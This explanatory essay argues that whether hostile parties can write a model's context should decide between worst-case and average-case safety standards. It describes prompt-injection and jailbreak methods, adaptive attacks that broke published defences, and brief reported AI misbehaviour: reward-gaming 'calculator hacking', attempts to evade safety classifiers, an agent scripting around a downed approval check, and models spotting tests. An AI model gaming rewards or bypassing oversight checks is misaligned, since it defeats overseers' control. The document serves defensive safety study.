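# Who controls the model's context as the test for choosing a deployment safety standard

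## Who writes a model's context, and two kinds of safety standard

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers usually deploy each model in many settings at once, and someone has to decide whether it is safe enough for each one. Suppose one firm uses a model to summarise its own reports for staff. Another firm uses the same model as an agent, meaning a model that acts through software as well as answering, to look things up for customers on web pages that strangers wrote. The developer has tested the model on a large batch of typical tasks and found that it discloses something private in about two of every ten thousand. Is that figure enough to decide whether the model is safe for both firms to use?

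The summariser's test batch is plausibly representative of what it will see in use. Next month's reports will look much like this month's, and nobody writes a quarterly report to trick the software that will summarise it. The web agent is in a worse position because anyone can publish a web page, and some people do so to make agents misbehave. Its owner can learn from the developer's figure only how the agent does on the pages that happened to be in the batch.

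The same model can be much more vulnerable to the same kind of attack in one deployment than in another. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 on prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards around the model, such as filters and access rules, lowered that last figure only to 57.1%. Opus 4.6 is now an old model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports its largest agentic safety gains in this area. But the Opus 4.6 results all came from the same model, in settings that differed in what it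 saw and what it could do.

### What a context contains

A model's context is all the text and other input it receives before producing its next output. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, splits the context into a system prompt, a user message and a set of data segments. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions ("you are a support assistant, do not discuss competitors"). The user message is whatever the user types. The data segments are everything else: documents retrieved by search, results from software tools, web pages, messages from other agents, and notes stored from earlier sessions. The context also includes the model's own earlier output, since its previous replies in a conversation are part of the input for the next one.

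These parts have different authors, and some have several. A developer writes the system prompt but never sees most of what follows it. A tool result may come from the firm's own database or from a page a stranger edited an hour ago. Stored memory can carry text from any of the other parts into later sessions. The model's earlier output is a response to all of them, so a person who shaped the start of a conversation has some influence over the rest. Developers rank the parts by authority and train models to treat data segments as material to work on, never as instructions. But the model receives all the parts as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and any token can in principle influence what the model does next.

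None of this changes the weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed during use. Two people can send different text to identical copies of a model and get very different behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, with no attempt at trickery, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to every version. For Llama-3.1-8B, a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had about a one in eight million chance of getting a harmful answer. One of its rewrites, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", had a 28% chance.

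### The two standards

Let h(c) be the probability that the model behaves harmfully in context c. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same context can yield a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when they took a single most-likely answer to each. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. For most of the 313 requests, then, h(c) was small but not zero.

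Someone also has to decide what "harmfully" means for each product. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, give the example of a model that helps novelists brainstorm, which might reasonably write scenes that a children's maths tutor should not. So h depends on both the model and a judgement about what counts as harmful in a particular use.

Two further objects are necessary. The deployment distribution, D, is the collection of contexts the model meets in real use, each weighted by how often it occurs. The set A contains every context that an adversary can produce, where an adversary is someone who writes part of the context in order to make the model fail. With these, the average-case standard is a limit on the mean of h over D:

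Σ D(c) × h(c) ≤ α

and the worst-case standard is a limit on the largest value of h in A:

max h(c), over all c in A, ≤ β

Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's side almost the same way. They hold the developer's instructions and the user's request fixed, let the attacker insert any string of a given length, and take the highest probability of success any such string achieves.

A toy example with four contexts illustrates the difference. In this example, the harm is that the model discloses something it should have kept private, and the two deployments receive the same kinds of text in slightly different proportions.

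| Context | h(c) | Share of the summariser's tasks | Share of the web agent's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine text | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Long text with garbled tables | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Text that quotes somebody's instructions to somebody else | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| Text that a stranger wrote to extract private data | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The summariser's mean is 0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00020. The web agent's mean, which includes the fourth row, is about 0.00025, so the two deployments are nearly the same on average. But a stranger who wants the agent to fail can produce the fourth context at will, so the agent's maximum is 0.5, two thousand times its mean. The summariser has no adversary, so there is no set A to take a maximum over, and even the worst context it meets has an h of only 0.002.

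Tightening α does not help much. To pass the summariser and fail the agent, a limit on the mean would have to lie between 0.00020 and 0.00025, and nobody would have a reason to choose a limit in that range. The problem does not depend on these particular numbers. If the hostile page appeared in only one in a million tasks but worked every time, it would add one in a million to the mean, and an attacker who could write it would still always succeed.

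*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies worst-query risk, the largest h among n queries drawn at random from a distribution. This risk grows with n, because more draws turn up rarer contexts. In the toy model it would usually be 0.002 over a thousand of the agent's tasks and almost certainly 0.5 over a hundred thousand. Worst-query risk is useful to know when a deployment is about to grow, but it isn't a worst case in the sense above, because an attacker can choose a rare context directly.

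### Sampling and search

A usable standard needs a measure (the mean or maximum of h), a threshold (α or β), and a kind of evidence relevant to the measure. In practice, the two standards differ most in the evidence they need.

Evidence about a mean comes from sampling. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI drew conversations uniformly at random from a recent ChatGPT deployment, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts. Across four releases and roughly 1.3 million conversations, the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a misbehaviour they call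 calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2.

That is decent evidence about ordinary use, but it is almost no evidence about the fourth row of the table. A random sample of 3,000 of the web agent's tasks would miss the hostile page about three times in four. A larger sample would include it, but would correctly show that it is very rare. Williams and colleagues offer their method for estimating frequencies, and still regard stress tests as crucial for rare, severe failures.

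To gather evidence about a maximum, the tester plays the adversary and searches for the context with the highest h. Nobody can search exhaustively. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate in *AUTOPI* that there are around 10^250 possible injected strings of just 50 tokens. Testers therefore use adaptive attackers, which revise the attack after seeing how the target responded. In the *AUTOPI* method, one language model writes planted instructions using each of 132 known sub-techniques in turn, a second model judges the results, and the first reworks the failed attempts. The result is an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker succeeds within the attempt budget, which is the number of tries the test allows. The rate means little without the budget, as the climb from 17.8% to 78.6% for Opus 4.6 shows.

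One successful attack establishes that the maximum is at least as high as the h of that context, but an unsuccessful search doesn't establish that the maximum is low, because it may have missed the worst contexts. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model may contain failures that current search methods miss. Even good searches miss failures. The AUTOPI paper cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios, but resisted in only 36% when the attacker could only format the planted text to look like another turn of the conversation. The general search had therefore missed many successful attacks.

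Attack results can't be converted into estimates of how often a model fails, or the reverse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability. Damianakis and Psounis say their own attack results do not estimate real-world risk, since real attackers seldom know the target so well or get so many tries. Developers therefore collect both kinds of evidence. Anthropic's document on Opus 5 reports that in internal use the model tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. It also covers tests against adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and web browsing. A firm with one deployment to approve still has to know which set of results to base its decision on.

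### Whose hostile text, and the test

Hostile text can come from the user or from someone else. The first kind of attack is called a jailbreak and the second a prompt injection, though people often confuse the terms, as the software developer Willison (2024) complained in a blog post. In a jailbreak, the adversary is typically the user, who controls the model's input directly (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026) and uses it to get the model to do what its developer has ruled out. In a prompt injection, the adversary is a third party who never talks to the model and only leaves text where the model will find it.

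Jailbreaks and third-party attacks also differ in whom they harm. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper about third parties who get models to write insecure code, observes that it is often unclear who the victim of a jailbreak is. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a phishing message may go on to defraud a stranger, or may just be curious. The victim of a third-party attack is usually the user, who makes an innocent request and ends up with insecure code or a leaked inbox.

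Damianakis and Psounis instead define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training, and a prompt injection as any attacker's text that overrides trusted instructions. By these definitions, a user who persuades a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has committed a "direct" prompt injection. The definitions are sensible for studying how attacks work, but for choosing a safety standard, who wrote the text matters more than the mechanism, so this user belongs with the jailbreakers.

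Wang and colleagues first ask of any test against attack, "Are users or external parties adversarial?" A proposed rule, called "the test" from here on, uses the answer to choose the safety standard. If an adversary can shape the model's context, the deployment must meet a worst-case standard, because an adversary chooses the contexts in which the model fails. If only the developer and ordinary users (those not trying to make the model fail) shape it, an average-case standard is enough.

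Under this rule, the summariser needs a good average, and the developer's figure is sufficient. The rule is harder to apply in three cases: agents that read untrusted web pages for ordinary users, services where many ordinary users and a few hostile ones use the same message box, and users who begin with ordinary requests and gradually move into misuse.

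## Why a hostile author calls for a worst-case standard

A model that fails in two of every ten thousand ordinary tasks may fail nearly every time when someone is trying to make it fail. The average failure rate over normal use doesn't account for an adversary who can choose the context, retry when an attempt fails, and use each failure to improve the next attempt.

### Selection

In the web agent example, the hostile page made up one task in ten thousand, so its h of 0.5 barely changed the mean. Weighting a context by how often it occurs makes sense when contexts arrive by chance. An attacker's success rate is also a weighted mean, Σ Q(c) × h(c), but the attacker chooses the weights Q. An attacker who knows which context works best will put all the weight on it, and the success rate then no longer depends on the deployment distribution D. The attacker can send a context that ordinary use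 would produce once in a century as easily as a common one.

Security engineers have long known that a hostile author calls for a worst-case standard. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham (1995) wrote about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that machines use to identify users and authorise payments. Engineers usually plan for what the paper calls Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident. A network under an opponent's control is Satan's computer, and its answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

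One of their cases is a British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, where the cash machine could check it, but did not tie the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder put somebody else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and took the other person's money. Honest customers do not rewrite their cards, so the failure rate over honest withdrawals was zero, and testing a million of them would not have revealed the fraud.

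Random testing can miss even failures that do occur by chance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) compares a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of telling them apart, but a deliberate search may find the failure. The paper gives three reasons for such a search: to defend against a real adversary, to learn how badly a system can behave in an unpredictable world, and to compare machines with people. Only the first depends on who writes the input. The second could justify a worst-case standard even for a system with no adversaries, if its failures would be grave enough.

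An attacker can select only from contexts they can write, so the set A has to match a real attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that researchers on image classifiers had often got this wrong. Most papers on defences assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly, but they found no convincing example of a real attacker under that restriction. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a spammer writes the whole message from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues asked what an attacker is able to do, whether the attacker chooses the starting point, and who moves first.

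What an attacker is able to change can completely alter a defence's result. The best defence at the time for a handwritten-digit classifier had withstood every attack that kept the change to each pixel within a set limit. Gilmer and colleagues altered the background while leaving the digit legible, and the defended classifier got every image wrong. When they instead drew random lines across the image, they needed a median of six queries to cause an error. With a language model, a chatbot's user can write nearly anything in the message box, while a stranger who plants text on a web page controls one passage among several. The worst case has to be taken over the contexts that the attacker in question can produce, because a maximum over the wrong set is no better a guide than the mean.

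### How short a prompt can be enough

Even if training has made bad behaviour very rare, an attacker may not need a very long or strange prompt to bring it out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a few sentences are enough.

They treat the model, before it receives any prompt, as a mixture of two sources of text:

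P = w × P₋ + (1 − w) × P₊

P₋ is the ill-behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and w is the weight of P₋, which may be tiny. Each sentence gets a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. The theorem requires w to be above zero. It also requires the expected score of P₋ to be at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes first. Finally, the two sources must stay distinguishable. For sentences drawn one after another from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must average more than a fixed number d.

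From there the proof is close to ordinary Bayesian updating. A model that continues a text is in effect working out which source the text came from. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds on P₋ by about e^d, so the odds grow exponentially with the number of sentences. For any small ε, there is therefore a prompt of

(1/d) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the model's expected score is below γ + ε. In other words, the whole model now behaves almost as badly as its worst part.

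The weight w enters this formula only through its logarithm. For models of the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate that d lies between 5 and 20 and ln(1/w) between 18 and 30. With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, an attacker needs 4.4 sentences, in practice five, to bring out an ill-behaved part with a weight of one in a hundred million. If further training makes that part ten thousand times rarer, the attacker needs 6.3 sentences, in practice seven. Other precautions also have a limited effect. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the required prompt in proportion to its own length, and picking the best of n answers adds only ln(n)/d sentences.

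Wolf and colleagues tested this on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They could not extract the model's ill-behaved part, so they trained a copy to display an unwanted attitude and drew prompts from the copy. After about three sentences of these prompts, the original had moved most of the way towards the copy's behaviour. A standard good-behaviour prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They also found that d was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before safety training. They conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to single out.

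You can split any probability distribution into two parts, so the mixture itself assumes very little. The theorem also assumes that one part stays bad after every possible prompt and that the two parts stay distinguishable. These assumptions are much stronger, and the experiment supports them only for a stand-in copy of an old, small model. If training removed a behaviour altogether, w would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also does not cover filters outside the model.

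The theorem is also limited by the kind of prompt it guarantees, which is itself a sample of the unwanted behaviour. A few bigoted sentences may well draw more bigotry from a company's chatbot, but someone who wants dangerous instructions can't open with several sentences of the instructions they lack. The theorem gives a good reason not to assume that a rare behaviour is hard to elicit, but it can't supply a figure for any current product.

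### Repetition

Suppose an attacker has a method that works with probability p on each try. If the tries are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose every try has the same 0.05% chance of success, or one in 2,000. The attacker then has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries and about a 92% chance in 5,000. To hold an attacker with 5,000 tries to a 10% chance, the developer would have to reduce the chance per try to about one in 47,000. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the same calculation for a 1% chance per try, where the chance of success reaches about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400.

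When an ordinary user gets a bad answer, the failure is just that one answer. An attacker who gets a refusal loses only a few seconds, can send another message, and usually needs only one success. An average counts each bad answer and each refusal once, so it doesn't account for the attacker's ability to keep trying.

The formula assumes that p stays fixed and that attempts are independent, and real tests depart from both assumptions. VentureBeat reported a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface. With p fixed at that rate, the formula predicts 79% success by the eighth attempt, but Anthropic's test took 200 attempts to reach 79%. This is probably because the test pooled easy scenarios, where attacks succeeded almost at once, with hard ones, where they kept failing.

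*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets p vary from one request to the next according to a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. The share of requests for which all N tries fail then shrinks as a power of N, far slower than the exponential decline in the simple formula. So putting an average p into that formula overstates the chances of an attacker who needs one particular thing. An attacker who will settle for anything harmful can choose the easiest request.

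Repetition also magnifies errors in the test. If an automated judge wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, it will record at least one false success in 63% of test cases with 200 tries each. A developer also has some control over k. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban an attacker after the first prohibited upload, so assuming unlimited tries would be wrong there, but a service that anyone can use anonymously lacks this protection.

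### Adaptation

So far the attacker has been repeating the same kind of attempt, but a real attacker reads the refusals and changes the approach. If pᵢ is the chance of success on try i, the chance of at least one success in k tries becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). Suppose p again starts at 0.05%, but the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise it by 1% of its current value. After 200 tries the chance of success is 27%, compared with 10% when p is fixed. It passes 92% before the 400th try, while an attacker with a fixed p needs 5,000 tries to get there. The growth rate is invented, but the example shows that even a small improvement per try can greatly reduce the number of tries an attacker needs.

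This is why Gilmer and colleagues ask who moves first. If attackers had to commit to a method before the developer built the model, the developer could collect examples of their attacks and train against them. In deployment, the developer usually releases the model first, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. Developers do patch models and filters, but attackers can study each patch too.

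In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or general-purpose search methods not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead tuned their attacks to each defence. Some of their methods used the model's internal gradients to improve the attack. Others had a language model propose attacks and learn from their scores, or used a search that kept the best candidates and varied them. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

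| How the defence works | Defences | Result of the tuned automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the model's prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% success against all three |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| Has a separate detector flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
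| Relies on a hidden check the attacker can't see | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% against MELON |

Against fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of attempts, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The attack success rate against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Human competitors collectively broke every scenario in a subset where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

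These percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and, for the detectors, access to the detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not have. They tested whether each defence could be broken, without considering the resources required. They still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. But a firm relying on the published figures would have believed that almost no attacks succeeded, when a determined attacker could succeed most of the time.

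Most of those twelve defences were research proposals, but a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested commercial models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacker was another language model, one without safety training, and it saw only the target's replies. The simplest attacks disguised each request in a fixed way, such as with a cipher. In others, the attacker reworded the request once to make it persuasive, without seeing any reply. The strongest attack was a tree search, in which the attacker tried several rewordings, dropped the weak ones and used the target's replies to develop the promising ones. A reply counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different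 company, agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.42% | 7.6% |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Tree search succeeded about fifty times as often as the fixed disguises against Opus 4.8 and more than a hundred times as often against Fable 5. A developer who tested only with well-known disguises would have concluded that both models were almost immune.

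Other results in the study complicate this account. About half of the tree search's successes came at its first step, and by the third step it found few new ones. So the attacker did learn, but it soon ran out of requests on which it could succeed. For Fable 5.1, a single rewording with no feedback did nearly as well as the full search. Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 came partly from returning empty replies more often. Among prompts that drew an answer, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5.

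Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model than was used on the other two, so Fable 5.1's higher figures may partly reflect a stronger attacker. The tests also left out a commercial product's filters and monitoring, which would lower the rates. But the search was shallow and no human expert took part, so given the results human attackers got in Nasr and colleagues, it would be rash to treat 8.8% as a ceiling.

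### The best attacker found

One objection to a worst-case standard is that nobody can apply it. Computing a true worst case is usually intractable, as Carlini and colleagues note. And if Wolf and colleagues are even roughly right, any model that retains a trace of a bad behaviour has some prompt that brings it out, so a literal limit on the maximum of h would fail every model and couldn't help anyone choose between deployments.

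Both points are correct about the literal maximum. In practice, a developer replaces it with the success rate of the best adaptive attacker found, given stated powers and a stated number of attempts. For example, a firm might require that an attacker who controls one document in the context, knows how the defences work and has 200 tries should succeed in no more than 1% of test scenarios. A tester can measure whether a model meets that requirement. It still differs from an average-case standard because the contexts come from someone who is trying to make the model fail.

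Each stated power affects the result. Carlini and colleagues say the tester should assume the attacker knows the defence's design, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle, and MELON's rise from 76% to 95% shows how much a test can miss without that assumption. The result also depends on how the judges' verdicts are combined. Pooled over the two attacks that Franco ran on all three models, Opus 4.8's failure rate was 1.4% when all five judges had to agree and 10.4% when one was enough. The first version of the study, from June 2026, used a majority vote of three judges and reported an 11.5% failure rate for Opus 4.8 under tree search, compared with 8.5% in the revised version.

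An attack success rate is still an average over test cases. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, where the usual robustness score takes the worst change to each image and averages over images. An attacker who can also choose the request succeeds more often than that average. Over the same two attacks, Fable 5.1 failed on 8.2% of attempts across all categories but on 45.6% of those involving psychological manipulation, so a firm that worries about manipulation should look at the second number.

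The attacker's budget may be better measured in computation than in number of tries. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that complies at once and a model that holds out until the tenth try both show a 100% attack success rate in a ten-try test. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, much as cryptographers measure a cipher by the work needed to break it. Against the final version of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, an attack that used the model's gradients needed about 504 trillion operations per request before half of the requests succeeded. Cycling through ready-made templates needed about 26 trillion. An attacker will choose the method that needs less computation, so a defence that only makes the other one harder achieves little.

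Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to raise this cost until it deters realistic attackers, rather than expect perfect robustness. That seems a sensible threshold, but these models fall far short of it. A single chip ran even the expensive attack on 200 requests in ten hours or less. Raising the cost also protects less when attackers share what they find, since only the first has to run the search.

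A stricter standard also has drawbacks for ordinary users. Gilmer and colleagues found that many defences for image classifiers made more mistakes on ordinary images. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, argues in a dissenting passage that designers should weigh these mistakes against errors under attack according to how often they expect an attacker to be present. In an example the paper reproduces, one defended classifier was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. This works poorly as a general rule because the frequency of attack depends on the model. People attack what they can break, so a low rate of attack measured before a weakness becomes known is a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Goodfellow's approach is more useful where the share of attackers is fairly stable, or where an attack does about as much damage as an ordinary mistake.

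Even a well-specified search can only give a provisional pass. With the earlier attack at p = 0.05%, a tester who makes 200 tries will see no success nine times in ten, while an attacker who makes 5,000 will succeed at least once nine times in ten. This assumes the tester has already thought of the right method. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the developer has to show that no attack works, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. According to Nasr and colleagues, the most evaluators can do is try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail.

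Anderson and Needham give an example of how long a flaw can go unnoticed. In 1978 Needham and Schroeder published a protocol of three short messages that let two parties confirm each other's identity. Someone who relayed messages between the parties could impersonate one of them to the other. The protocol was public and experts knew it well, but Lowe did not point out the attack until 17 years later. If a developer searches for attacks on a model for a few weeks and finds none, that result deserves less confidence than experts had in the protocol, because the model accepts almost any text. The developer also has to repeat the search whenever the model changes or a new kind of attack appears.

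## Why ordinary users allow an average-case standard

The firm that summarises its own reports has an easier problem than the web agent's owner. Some reports, such as long ones with garbled tables, make its model more likely to fail, but nobody goes looking for them to feed to the model. A random sample of the firm's reports will contain them about as often as its normal work does, so the firm can estimate how often its model fails without searching for the worst report anyone could write.

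### What a random sample can show

The expected number of failures over N tasks is N × Σ D(c) × h(c), which is N times the mean. If the summariser handles 50,000 reports a year, the toy mean of 0.0002 gives ten expected failures. If each failure does about the same damage, the firm's expected total harm is also proportional to the mean.

To estimate the mean failure rate, a tester draws tasks at random from D and counts the failures. If the true rate is 0.0002, a sample of 100,000 tasks will contain about 20 failures, give or take four or five. The tester doesn't need to know which reports are hard for the model, or why. An attacker would spoil the estimate by choosing different contexts and trying again after every refusal, but an ordinary user who gets a good summary has no reason to keep asking until a bad one appears.

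Serious failures are usually rarer than this, and a test may well find none. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − r)^n, or roughly e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn equals ln 20, which is about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/n, the tester would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

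A sample of 100,000 conversations with no failures puts the failure rate at no more than 3 in 100,000. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day, though the true number could be far lower, even zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million conversations with no failures.

If the automated grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. A tester who checks 20 kinds of failure and wants to be 95% sure of all 20 bounds at once also needs a bound of about 6/n for each. Before looking at real traffic from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that it would show no new kind of misalignment at or above roughly 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, which is the same 3 in 100,000. Their audit found none. They also point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably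 not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it would is about one in ten.

### Why a worst-case search misleads here

Suppose a firm is choosing between two models to summarise reports. Model A fails on every report that contains one particular string of nonsense characters, and on one in 100,000 other reports. Model B fails on one ordinary report in 1,000, but even its worst report makes it fail only 30% of the time. A thorough search for the worst input would find a failure rate of 100% for A and 30% for B. If the firm chose by that search, it would pick B, which would fail on its staff's ordinary reports a hundred times as often.

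A good enough attacker searching for a failure will nearly always find one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports prompt injection tests on four models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With the extra safeguards against injection off, the stronger of two automated attackers succeeded at least once in 36 or more of the 40 scenarios against every model. The older attacker succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 (9.3% of attempts, versus 2.7% against Opus 5), while the stronger one succeeded more often against Opus 5 (91%, versus 57% against Fable 5.1). A filter was passing many of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8, and the successful attacks happened there. These results matter a great deal to someone whose coding agent reads strangers' files, but neither ranking is evidence about which model makes fewer mistakes for a programmer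 working on their own code.

Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common after a model release. One used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI uses as a hard test for new models. This is less than a full worst-case search, but the prompts are selected for causing failures. The other used random samples of past traffic. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as chance, while the random samples did so in 12 of 13. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the gap is large, and the direction of change is the first thing a firm would want to know before switching models.

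Some of what a search finds may also, as Jones and colleagues point out, be too rare ever to come up in practice.

A worst-case standard can also inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and accepts that they will keep blocking some harmless requests. That may be reasonable on a public service that attackers can reach, but a firm whose only users are its own honest staff would gain very little from the wider margin.

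### When the sample stops being a guide

The sampling argument depends on the sample coming from the traffic the firm cares about. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, the API (through which other companies build on the model), the Codex coding tool and any conversation with an attached file. A law firm that spends its day uploading contracts is almost entirely outside that sample. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that prompts testers write by hand can be even less like real traffic, because they can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognise as tests. Pandey (2026) warns in *Your ML model passed every test* that test examples that nearly duplicate the training data make a model look better than it is.

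Traffic from the wrong population is still somewhat useful. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing a model.

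An average-case estimate also assumes that future use will resemble past use. People find new uses for a model, connect new tools to it, and ask about different things in exam season. Williams and colleagues separated the error this causes from the error caused by differences between their test setup and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect setup, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, far below their actual error of a factor of 21 on calculator hacking. So changes in what users wrote caused limited error across four releases in about eight months. They warn that this isn't evidence about a model with abilities its predecessors lacked, since old conversations won't contain requests that nobody thought worth making to earlier models. They also found that misbehaviour rates often changed more while one model was in service than between one model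 and the next, although changes to the system prompt make that comparison less clear. A firm would be wise to repeat its sampling every few weeks.

The rule of three also assumes that failures happen independently. Suppose a service has no failures for 364 days and then 109,500 on the day a search tool goes down. The yearly average is the same as with 300 failures every day, but a sample from any other day would show none. Users are also worse off, because nobody can deal with 109,500 failures in one day. Copies of a model share the same weights, so one trigger can affect every conversation at once. Williams and colleagues remark that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. In one case from Anthropic's system card, the automatic check that approves an agent's actions went down, and a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script for running its commands during future outages.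 A firm can partly guard against clustered failures by sampling over many weeks and including the bad days, but it can't sample a trigger that hasn't occurred yet.

The last problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether complete transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model can't distinguish simulated conversations from real ones, it can't behave well only in the simulated ones, which is a strong reason to test on real users' messages.

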